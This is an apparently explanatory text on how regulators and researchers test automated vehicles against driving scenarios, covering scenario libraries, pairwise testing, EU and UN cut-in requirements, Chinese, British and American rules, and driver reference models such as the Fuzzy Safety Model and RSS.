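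StreetWise is the most useful of these for estimating crash rates because it provides the exposure figures needed. PEGASUS is almost no use for testing a city robotaxi. Its successor, V&V Methods, extended the work. However, *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), by the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM), found no clearly identified German method for choosing which scenarios to test.

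The number of scenarios in a library is a poor measure of its variety. A library could reach 250,000 entries with only 278 logical scenarios if each had 900 concrete versions, as the simple two-parameter cut-in does. Counts from two libraries may also not be comparable, because one may store a situation as a single logical scenario while the other stores every concrete version of it.

*Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) describes an ideal in which every manufacturer would have to demonstrate its vehicles' performance on a common international database. Because scenarios differ between countries and the timetable was tight, it suggests that manufacturers might first build their own databases, show that their tools cover enough scenarios, and merge the databases later. The libraries in the table are still separate. DGITM reports that Britain, which commissioned the Warwick research, has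 argued internationally for a scenario database, and that a British project called MUSICC studied how to share scenario libraries. Companies have a reason not to share theirs, because recording and labelling traffic is expensive and a good collection is worth money to competitors.

### Ten billion scenarios or about a hundred

Even one logical scenario can contain more concrete scenarios than testers can practically run. Suppose it has ten parameters, such as the gap, the closing speed, the duration of the lane change and the wetness of the road, and testers try ten values of each. That makes ten billion concrete scenarios. If each lasted ten seconds, one computer running them one after another in real time would need about 3,200 years.

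Software testers have long reduced such numbers with pairwise testing, which requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one test, rather than every full combination. For example, a gap of 10 metres must appear at least once with each closing speed and at least once with each degree of wetness. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 4,500 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

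At least 100 tests are necessary, because the gap and the closing speed alone have 100 combinations and each test contains only one. Exactly 100 would be enough only if no pair ever appeared twice. Mathematicians have ruled that out for ten parameters with ten values, since such a set of tests would imply a geometric structure (a projective plane of order ten) that a computer search showed in 1989 not to exist. But 121 tests are enough, and the construction is short. Number each parameter's values from 0 to 9 and pretend that there is an eleventh value, 10. Then take every combination of two numbers a and b between 0 and 10, and in each test give parameter number i the value

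xᵢ = (a + i × b) mod 11,

which is the remainder after dividing by 11. Because 11 is prime, the values of any two parameters determine a and b. Every pair of values therefore appears in exactly one of the 121 tests. Finally, wherever the imaginary eleventh value comes up, replace it with any real one.

Pairwise testing reduces ten billion tests to 121, but it doesn't guarantee that every combination of three or more conditions is tested. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes only when a car cuts in at a short gap, the road is wet and the other driver brakes straight afterwards. The 121 tests include a short gap on a wet road, a short gap with braking, and braking on a wet road, but they may well not include all three conditions at once. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests can cover at most 12% of them. Covering every combination of three values would take at least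 1,000 tests, and every combination of four at least 10,000.

Pairwise testing also treats all pairs alike, however common or dangerous they are. With ten values instead of thirty, the tested gaps are about 10 metres apart rather than 3, so it is easier to miss a crash that happens only at a gap between two tested values. Some pairs, such as heavy snow and 30°C, are impossible, and removing them means rearranging the tests. "100% pairwise coverage" includes only the parameters that somebody chose. If none of them describes a trailer, the tests could reach 100% without including one.

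Functional scenarios, which are described in words, have the same problem. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) proposes building them by combining lists of road layout types, manoeuvres, traffic hazards, malfunctions and visibility problems. It recommends in particular combining hazards, poor visibility and malfunctions, so that designers do not omit rare but severe situations. Pairwise testing could miss these situations because they combine three conditions.

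### The European Union's short list

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles. In type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. It contains a minimum set of scenarios, which manufacturers must use wherever they are relevant to the ODD:

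- changing lanes;
- turning and crossing at junctions;
- emergencies involving a braking vehicle ahead, a cut-in, a pedestrian or a cyclist;
- entering and leaving a motorway;
- passing a toll station;
- valet parking.

Some of these come with numbers. For a cut-in, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above a limit at the moment when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the ego vehicle's lane. The limit is

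TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the ego vehicle's maximum braking, ρ its reaction time of 0.1 seconds and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the time needed to brake away the closing speed. The other two account for the gap lost before the brakes work fully. The regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s² for most vehicles but only 2.4 m/s² for those with standing or unbelted passengers, who could fall.

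| Closing speed | Limit for most vehicles | Limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The hardest cut-in from the first section had a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, for a TTC of 1.25 seconds. That is above the 0.92-second limit for an ordinary car at that speed, so the car's ADS must avoid the crash. This is demanding, because a one-second reaction would be too slow. For a bus with standing passengers the limit is 1.83 seconds, so its ADS need not avoid the same crash. Nor must an ADS avoid a crash if the other road user was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The limits apply in all weather. No car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a manufacturer would presumably have to exclude ice from the ODD or make the vehicle drive much more slowly there.

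In towns and on rural roads, the requirement for people crossing the road depends on whether the ADS has a clear view of them. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less, or a visible cyclist at 15 km/h or less. If something hides the person, the ADS only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car that slowed from 50 km/h and hit a hidden child at 30 km/h would meet that requirement. Another part of the regulation requires the ADS to anticipate hidden pedestrians and cyclists, but gives no number.

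Manufacturers may depart from the listed parameters if they document their own assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. They must also generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD, including failures, and document how they did it. The regulation calls for both data and expert knowledge, and it divides the resulting scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. An appendix gives starting examples, including animals, debris and shopping carts. The cut-out appears only in this appendix, without numbers, so manufacturers must set their own parameter ranges for it. According to the appendix, these ranges shouldn't be limited to values already recorded.

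The regulation suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a third of the American rate. By the formula in the first section, a fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets the target. Scenario tests could replace those miles only with reliable figures for how often vehicles encounter each scenario. The approval authority spot-checks the documents and may test any of the performance requirements itself.

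In March 2026 the European Commission added a much more detailed list for automated valet parking. It wanted to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, starting with parking systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with anything on or entering their path ahead. In one test, engineers place the smallest object that the system is supposed to detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just past the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios. A fixed list is more convincing for car parks than for public roads, because car parks are small and have slow traffic and few kinds of road user.

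### The United Nations rules of June 2026

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted worldwide rules for ADS on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

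Neither text automatically applies everywhere. The United Nations notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The global regulation depends on countries adopting it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

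In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on management systems, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records this explanation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise notes that the global draft has no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. In practice, the process has five parts:

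1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and controls risks throughout development and service.
2. It tests the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.
3. It writes a safety case showing that the ADS can drive safely within its ODD.
4. An assessor examines this evidence and runs confirmatory tests, a limited number of checks on whether the vehicle behaves as the safety case claims.
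5. After the vehicle enters service, the manufacturer monitors it and reports problems.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises these duties for the global regulation, except the assessor's. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

The global regulation has an annex on scenarios, and some of its entries contain numbers. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the drafting group proposed in May 2026 a deceleration of 4 m/s² for two rows of one table, which cover the vehicle falling back to a stable, lower-risk state. But the annex scenarios matter less when the main question is whether the safety case as a whole is convincing.

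The assessor then has to judge whether the manufacturer tested enough scenarios. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, proposed in April 2026, lists four things to examine together: the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the categories of scenario and the traffic rules. It adds that none of them alone can establish coverage. This seems right, since a manufacturer could test every category of scenario but only in daylight, or every kind of weather but only on empty roads.

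A second proposal, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), deals with the confirmatory tests. The assessor would choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. The tests could take place in simulation, and could be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. A test outside the ODD could show, for example, whether a system for dry roads recognises heavy rain and stops safely. The engineering society SAE's proposal, *ADS* (2026), would also let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence. Without this power, an assessor would mostly check scenarios the manufacturer had chosen.

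Flexible rules of this kind suit different vehicles, from shuttles to motorway trucks, and they will not become outdated as quickly as a list. They also rely heavily on the assessor, so two authorities could examine the same safety case and ask for different tests. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can affect roads in many others. The drafters have written guidance to make decisions more consistent, but it is not binding.

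Official papers from the autumn of 2026 show that work on the assessment is unfinished. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A Japanese paper raises the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Regulators can see little of how such a model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce a failure, which makes scenario testing difficult because it depends on repeating the same situation. Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States have jointly proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

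UNECE records that OICA, the international association of car makers, welcomed the way the texts bridge the two systems of certification, and asked for more harmonisation. FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, supported the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework that will need refinement, rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

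### China, Britain and the United States

China has gone further than the UN towards prescribed tests. Its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. It sets requirements for specific scenarios, including some tailored to Chinese traffic, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) by SESEC, Europe's standardisation office in China. Authorities will review each company's safety procedures and audit its safety file, and an independent body will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

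A second Chinese standard, still in draft, would test whether autonomous vehicles obey traffic rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the Newly Possible website, connects it to an August 2026 draft revision of the road traffic law. The revision would require an autonomous vehicle to pass such a test at a qualified institution before its maker could get permission to produce or import it. If both drafts are adopted, China will have fixed tests with a legal pass mark alongside the broader safety file.

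Britain has a major scenario library but no statutory list of scenarios. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law thus sets a standard for the outcome, and scenario tests are part of the evidence that a vehicle meets it.

The United States has no mandatory scenario tests for ADS. NHTSA published a list of about 50 functional scenarios in 2018, which DGITM traces to the agency's 2007 crash typology, but did not specify how to run the tests or what counts as a pass. NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until at least July 2027. The new version may include chapters on the safety case, driving skills and testing methods.

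### For and against a finite list

In 2024, after two years of work on generating scenarios by combination, DGITM examined whether a regulator should publish a list of scenarios at all. The earlier work had shown that a method can produce thousands of scenarios without proving that the manufacturer considered every reasonably foreseeable one, that the vehicle has a response to each, or that the responses are safe enough. An authority therefore needs an independent way to check these points, and a list is the obvious candidate.

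The main objection to counting a pass on a published list as proof of safety is that the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. A manufacturer whose vehicle hit someone in an unlisted situation could point out that the vehicle had passed every test the regulator asked for. European law requires manufacturers to consider all foreseeable situations, and DGITM wants them to keep that duty. A short list also conflicts with the aim of covering as many situations as possible.

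DGITM therefore proposes using a list to find omissions. Suppose the list includes cyclists crossing away from a marked crossing, and a manufacturer seeking approval for city streets has no such scenario in its safety case. The regulator can reasonably suspect that the manufacturer did not consider everything foreseeable. If the safety case does include the scenario, the regulator learns only that the manufacturer did not omit this one. This seems a sensible use of a list, because even an incomplete one can expose a careless safety case.

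The list would contain families of common situations, described at the functional or logical level. For each family within the vehicle's ODD, the manufacturer would identify the most severe concrete scenarios that the vehicle must handle, which DGITM calls the severity envelope. Testers could then pick concrete scenarios at random from inside the envelope, which would also make it harder to tune a vehicle to known tests.

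The envelope rests on the assumption that a vehicle able to handle the most severe scenarios can also handle milder ones. This is often true of braking, since a car that can stop from 60 km/h can stop from 40. The assumption is less reliable when paths cross. A car 30 metres from a crossing point reaches it in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h and in 3 seconds at 36 km/h. If a cyclist occupies that point from 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, the faster car passes in front of the cyclist, but the slower one is on a collision course. The doubts that Neurohr and colleagues raised about machine-learned perception apply here too. Random tests inside the envelope would catch some of these failures, but only if testers run enough of them.

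The choice of families is also open to question. In September 2024, DGITM brought together government departments and technical organisations to draw up functional scenarios, and they came up with some that existing lists lacked. This suggests the existing lists were incomplete, and another meeting would presumably have added more. DGITM wants future lists to look beyond collisions between two vehicles and include crowded scenes, vulnerable road users and courtesy, such as slowing down to let someone merge. It suggests starting from general duties in the French highway code, such as "do not be surprised and do not surprise others". These duties apply to a wide range of situations, but it is much harder to define a pass mark for them than for stopping at a stop sign.

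## Cut-ins, lane changes and overtaking

The danger of a cut-in depends largely on the ego vehicle's speed, how fast it is closing on the other vehicle, the gap between them, and the other vehicle's lateral (sideways) speed.

The cut-ins in the first section could be assessed from the gap and the closing speed alone, because the other car kept its speed. If the other driver also brakes, the ego vehicle's speed matters too. Suppose a car cuts in 25 metres ahead of an ego vehicle that is 10 m/s faster, and its driver immediately brakes to a stop at 7 m/s². The ego vehicle starts braking 0.35 seconds later, at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s (54 km/h), it stops with about 3 metres to spare. From 35 m/s (126 km/h), it would need about 45 metres more than it has.

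The higher the lateral speed of the car cutting in, the less warning the ego vehicle gets, from plenty when the car drifts across over three seconds to almost none when it swerves. The warning helps only if the ego vehicle's software responds to it, and the official rules and models differ mainly on when it should start responding.

### The boundary in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to Level 3 automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. According to the UN treaty record, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

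The system must avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in if, at the moment of lane intrusion,

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The formula follows from the braking distance. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the ego vehicle gets 3.5 metres closer during the 0.35 seconds it needs to detect the danger and build up braking force. It then brakes at 6 m/s², and getting rid of the 10 m/s takes another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 11.8 metres, and dividing by the closing speed gives a TTC of 1.18 seconds.

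| Closing speed | TTC limit | Gap at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40 m |

The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles has the same form but allows most vehicles 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35. Germany's *ALKS* (2020) explained the reasons for the cut-in requirement at a meeting where the terms of the formula were still undecided.

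Like the European rule, the requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. Here, that distance is measured from the outside of the vehicle's nearest front tyre. The requirement also applies only if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed lower than the ego vehicle's.

The 0.72-second condition excludes abrupt lane changes from the formula. If a car's tyre starts half a metre from the marking and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, it reaches the measuring point in about 0.53 seconds, which is too soon for the formula to apply.

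The steady-speed condition also excludes a driver who cuts in close and then brakes. A separate paragraph requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but not if that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance, so neither requirement covers this case. The system still has a general duty to avoid causing foreseeable and preventable collisions, and it may not switch itself off in such cases, but the regulation sets no numerical criterion for them.

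### Waiting for the lane line

The table shows a strange consequence of measuring at the lane line. In this example, a car starts to move over when it is 30 metres ahead and the ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s. The cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, with the lane marking halfway between them. The ego vehicle does nothing until the regulation's measuring point, then takes 0.35 seconds to brake.

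| Lateral speed | Time to the measuring point | Gap by then | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2.2 s | 8 m | 11 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.1 s | 19 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1.8 m/s | 0.6 s | 24 m | 2.5 m/s² |

The slowest cut-in gives the most warning, but it is the only one in which this vehicle cannot avoid a collision by braking. If the vehicle had responded 0.75 seconds after the other car began to move, braking at 2.2 m/s² would have been enough in all three cases.

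The formula does not penalise the wait, because a gap of 8 metres is below the limit of 11.8 metres and the collision therefore counts as one the system need not avoid. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles cutting in, but assessors have no formula for checking it. An annex partly makes up for this with two reference models of a competent and careful human driver. If the modelled driver avoids a crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

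### The careful-driver model

In the older of the two models, the driver can only brake, not steer, and responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. **Perception.** Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
2. **Delay.** Moving from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
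3. **Braking.** The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 4 metres during perception, 7.5 during the delay and about 9.5 during braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone.

In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has to move almost 0.8 metres from the edge of the wandering zone to the formula's measuring point. At a lateral speed of 1 m/s, the driver's 21-metre gap has shrunk to 13 metres by that point, close to the formula's 12. At 0.5 m/s, the driver needs a gap of only 5 or 6 metres there, having had more time to react. At 1.8 m/s, the driver needs about 17 metres and would crash in some cut-ins that the formula requires the system to avoid. The driver model is weakest in abrupt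 cut-ins, because its perception time and delay stay the same however urgent the situation is.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed the other model, which the regulation now includes, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). The model is "fuzzy", meaning that it grades danger from 0 to 1 instead of treating a situation as either safe or unsafe. Its driver starts braking gently while the danger is still some way off.

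The model first runs a lateral check, which determines whether the vehicles' paths will meet. The other vehicle must be ahead, slower, and moving towards the ego vehicle's lane. The model then compares how long the other vehicle needs to cover the sideways distance with how long the ego vehicle needs to get completely past it. If the ego vehicle would be past at least 0.1 seconds before the other vehicle covers that distance, the model does not brake.

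**Longitudinal check.** Next, the model calculates two danger values from the gap. The proactive value covers the possibility that the other driver brakes hard. It depends on two distances,

d(safe) = 0.75 vₑ + vₑ² / (2 × 4) − vₒ² / (2 × 7) + 2

d(unsafe) = 0.75 vₑ + vₑ² / (2 × 6) − vₒ² / (2 × 7),

where vₑ is the ego vehicle's speed and vₒ the other vehicle's. The driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, and the other vehicle can brake at 7 m/s². At the safe distance, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. At the unsafe distance, the ego vehicle needs its maximum of 6 m/s². After subtracting a 2-metre margin from the gap, the model sets the proactive value to 0 at the safe distance and 1 at the unsafe one, with a straight line in between.

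The critical value is calculated the same way but assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle is not yet braking, the two distances are 0.75 v + v² / (2 × 4) and 0.75 v + v² / (2 × 6), where v is the closing speed.

**Reaction.** If the critical value is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive value. Otherwise it brakes at 4 m/s², plus 2 m/s² times the critical value. Braking starts after the 0.75-second reaction time and builds up gradually.

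For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s and another car at 20 m/s, the results are:

| Gap | Proactive value | Critical value | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 0 | 0 | none |
| 90 m | 0.52 | 0 | 2.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

In the 90-metre row, the ego vehicle needs about 10 seconds to pass the other car. If the cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, a drift of less than 0.2 m/s is enough to trigger the lateral check. Cars that stay in their lanes often drift that much, so the model would brake for them unnecessarily, at 2 m/s².

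The response is not always graded, either. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which uses the model as a reference, notes that the safe and unsafe distances are identical when the ego vehicle is already braking and will be slower than the other car by the end of the reaction time. The critical value then jumps straight from 0 to 1.

### How the models compare with human drivers

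Mattas and colleagues tested four models on drone recordings of German motorways: a simulated driver that follows the regulation's formula, the careful driver, their own Fuzzy Safety Model, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye.

The test used the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision (TTC) fell to 5 seconds or less. None ended in a crash, so a good model should classify all of them as preventable. The test also included 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where any braking by a model counted as a false alarm.

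| Model | Cut-ins wrongly judged unpreventable (of 99) | False alarms (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the formula and the careful-driver model got wrong, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². Some had started slowing down seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. This is good evidence that anticipation explains the difference.

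The Fuzzy Safety Model braked unnecessarily in 6.5% of the pairs, though usually gently. RSS did so in only 0.3% but braked much harder, which could surprise the drivers behind. The human drivers slowed at some point in 78% of the pairs, for whatever reason, so slight braking is not unusual.

The test favours cautious models, because the recordings contain no crashes. A model that called every cut-in preventable would score a perfect 0 out of 99. Mattas and colleagues may also have slightly understated the careful driver's performance. The 2023 regulation gives it a perception time of 0.4 seconds, but they had it wait until the other car had moved a further 0.72 metres sideways. That takes 0.4 seconds at 1.8 m/s but 1.4 seconds at 0.5 m/s, so their careful driver reacted late to slow cut-ins.

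Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) ran a harder test of the two driver models in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, they removed the human driver's braking, let the car continue at a constant speed, and put a model in control. If the model had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

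The careful-driver model braked in 34 of the near-crashes, typically half a second later than the human driver had, and crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast, which is when the model's fixed delays are most harmful. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human driver, and in five cases more than 2 seconds earlier. In one case, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

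In 63% of the near-crashes, the human drivers began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The careful driver model did so in 35% and the Fuzzy Safety Model in 71%.

The sample is small, and it excludes distracted drivers and those who swerved. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were probably not unusually skilled. A model of a "competent and careful" driver should at least match them, and the careful-driver model does not. An ADS that only matched it could crash where ordinary attentive people would not. The Fuzzy Safety Model could have the opposite fault, since by braking at the first slight drift it may avoid a crash that no human could have avoided. The regulation allows guidance from either model, although they can disagree about the same cut-in. Olleja and colleagues suggest making the response depend on urgency, for example through the other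 car's lateral speed. (Waymo's reference driver, which a later section covers, responds to surprising events instead.)

When the recording starts also affects the result. If a test begins with the other car already at the lane line, a vehicle that anticipates well will perform no better than one that waits. Mattas and colleagues extended their simulated cut-ins backwards in time so that the models could anticipate. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), which uses the same four models, found more generally that the effect of choosing different scenario parameters depends on the system under test.

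Testers can also use the Fuzzy Safety Model to choose scenarios, because its danger values rank preventable cut-ins by difficulty. Vass, Mattas and colleagues found in a test campaign that the ranking worked. An authority could use the ranking to make sure a random selection of tests includes some hard ones.

### The RSS safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of a driver's duty of care. RSS turns five common-sense rules, including not hitting someone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. Since they don't, RSS also assigns responsibility for crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that a road user is responsible if they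 failed to respond properly once the situation became unsafe.

For two vehicles going the same way, the safe distance is

d = vₑ ρ + ½ a ρ² + (vₑ + a ρ)² / (2b) − vₒ² / (2B).

Here ρ is the ego vehicle's response time, a is its maximum acceleration, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead. The formula covers a pessimistic case in which the vehicle ahead brakes at B while the ego vehicle accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

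Mattas and colleagues used 0.75 seconds for ρ, 3 m/s² for a and 6 m/s² for both b and B. These values give a safe distance of 77 metres when the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s. Regulation 157's formula gives 11.8 metres for the same speeds, because it assumes that the other car will not brake.

A car that cuts in 30 metres ahead therefore puts the ego vehicle well inside the RSS safe distance through no fault of its own. The ego vehicle must first stop any sideways movement towards the other car. If that is not enough, it must brake at 6 m/s² or more once its response time is over. In this example, restoring the safe distance would take about two seconds of braking and slow the ego vehicle to 18 m/s, which is slower than the car ahead. Braking at 2.2 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact if the other car kept its speed.

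By contrast, Regulation 157 requires the system to restore its following distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency. This seems more sensible in dense motorway traffic, where hard braking could cause a crash behind the vehicle. DGITM suggests a separate family of scenarios for such secondary accidents, in which the response to one road user endangers another.

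RSS can even cause a crash with a car that is cutting in. In some of the simulations by Mattas and colleagues, the other car drifted over so slowly that the ego vehicle would have passed it safely without braking. RSS braked anyway, which kept the ego vehicle alongside until the cars collided. However, Mattas and colleagues used RSS as a simulated driver for their comparison, whereas its developers designed it to limit how another system drives.

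An adaptive cruise control can be provably safe without braking abruptly when a car cuts in. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek designed one that combines a controller built for comfort with a provably safe backup. After a cut-in, the backup applies emergency braking gradually, and most threats pass before the braking reaches full force.

### The ego vehicle's own choices

The formula and both driver models take the ego vehicle's speed at the start of the cut-in as given, but the ego vehicle chose that speed. Suppose it is passing a slow queue in the next lane at a closing speed of 20 m/s. By the regulation's formula, it needs a gap of 40 metres if someone pulls out. If it had slowed to a closing speed of 10 m/s, it would need only 12 metres. Many human drivers slow down next to a queue for this reason, before any car pulls out, but a test with a fixed starting speed cannot show whether the ego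 vehicle would do the same.

The gap to the vehicle ahead is also a design choice. Regulation 157 sets a minimum of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, for cars at 60 km/h and refers to national rules at higher speeds. A longer gap leaves more room to brake but may lead more drivers to cut in. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* found that the time headway required of the ego vehicle determined how much a driving system gained from training on generated scenarios.

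### Cut-outs that reveal a stopped vehicle

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slow or stationary. Both of the regulation's driver models start reacting only when the departing vehicle's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane. The ego vehicle then has to brake from its full speed to a complete stop.

At 60 km/h, the careful driver model needs about 42 metres to perceive the danger, react and stop. It follows two seconds, or 33 metres, behind the vehicle ahead, so it can stop if the stationary car is at least 9 metres beyond that vehicle's rear. If the stationary car were any closer, the vehicle ahead would almost certainly hit it before getting out of the way. This explains why Mattas and colleagues found no unpreventable cut-outs at 60 km/h with any of the three models they tried.

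At 130 km/h, the ego vehicle's driver needs 138 metres to stop but follows only 72 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If the stationary car is less than 66 metres beyond the rear of that vehicle, the ego vehicle hits it. The driver ahead can swerve out of the lane within that distance, and the simulations produced some unavoidable crashes at motorway speeds.

A longer following distance would help here. With a three-second gap, the ego vehicle would be 108 metres behind the vehicle ahead and could stop even for a car only 30 metres beyond it. Mattas and colleagues conclude that anticipation cannot help, because the risk is unknown until the vehicle ahead moves, but this is true only if the following distance is fixed.

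### The ego vehicle's own lane changes

When the ego vehicle changes lanes, it can become the vehicle that cuts in. Under Regulation 157, the ego vehicle must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s² during ordinary lane changes, unless national traffic rules are more specific. That is half the braking expected of the system when another vehicle cuts in. The vehicle behind is also allowed 0.4 seconds to react before it has to brake if the ego vehicle detected it for at least a second while moving towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The two vehicles must stay at least as far apart as the ego vehicle travels in one second.

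If the sensors detect nobody, the system must assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, an ego vehicle doing 100 km/h must allow for one approaching at 160 km/h. The closing speed is 16.7 m/s, so the distance needed is

16.7 × 0.4 + 16.7² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 × 1 ≈ 81 metres.

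A system whose sensors reach less far to the rear would have to speed up first or stay in its lane.

Two vehicles may also move into the same empty lane from opposite sides. To prevent this, the regulation requires the system to judge whether another vehicle might move over, using early cues such as that vehicle's indicator, its movements and the traffic around it. If the system cannot see indicators in part of the relevant area, it generally may not start the lane change while another vehicle is in that part. The regulation's formula for cut-ins by other vehicles, however, includes no such early cues.

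### Motorcycles

The wandering zone and the measuring point suit cars better than motorcycles. A motorcyclist can ride a metre from the middle of the lane without intending to leave it, but the careful-driver model would treat this as the start of a cut-in. Conversely, a motorcycle riding along the lane marking between two rows of cars may never get its tyre 30 centimetres into the ego vehicle's lane, even though its handlebars are already there, so the cut-in formula would never apply.

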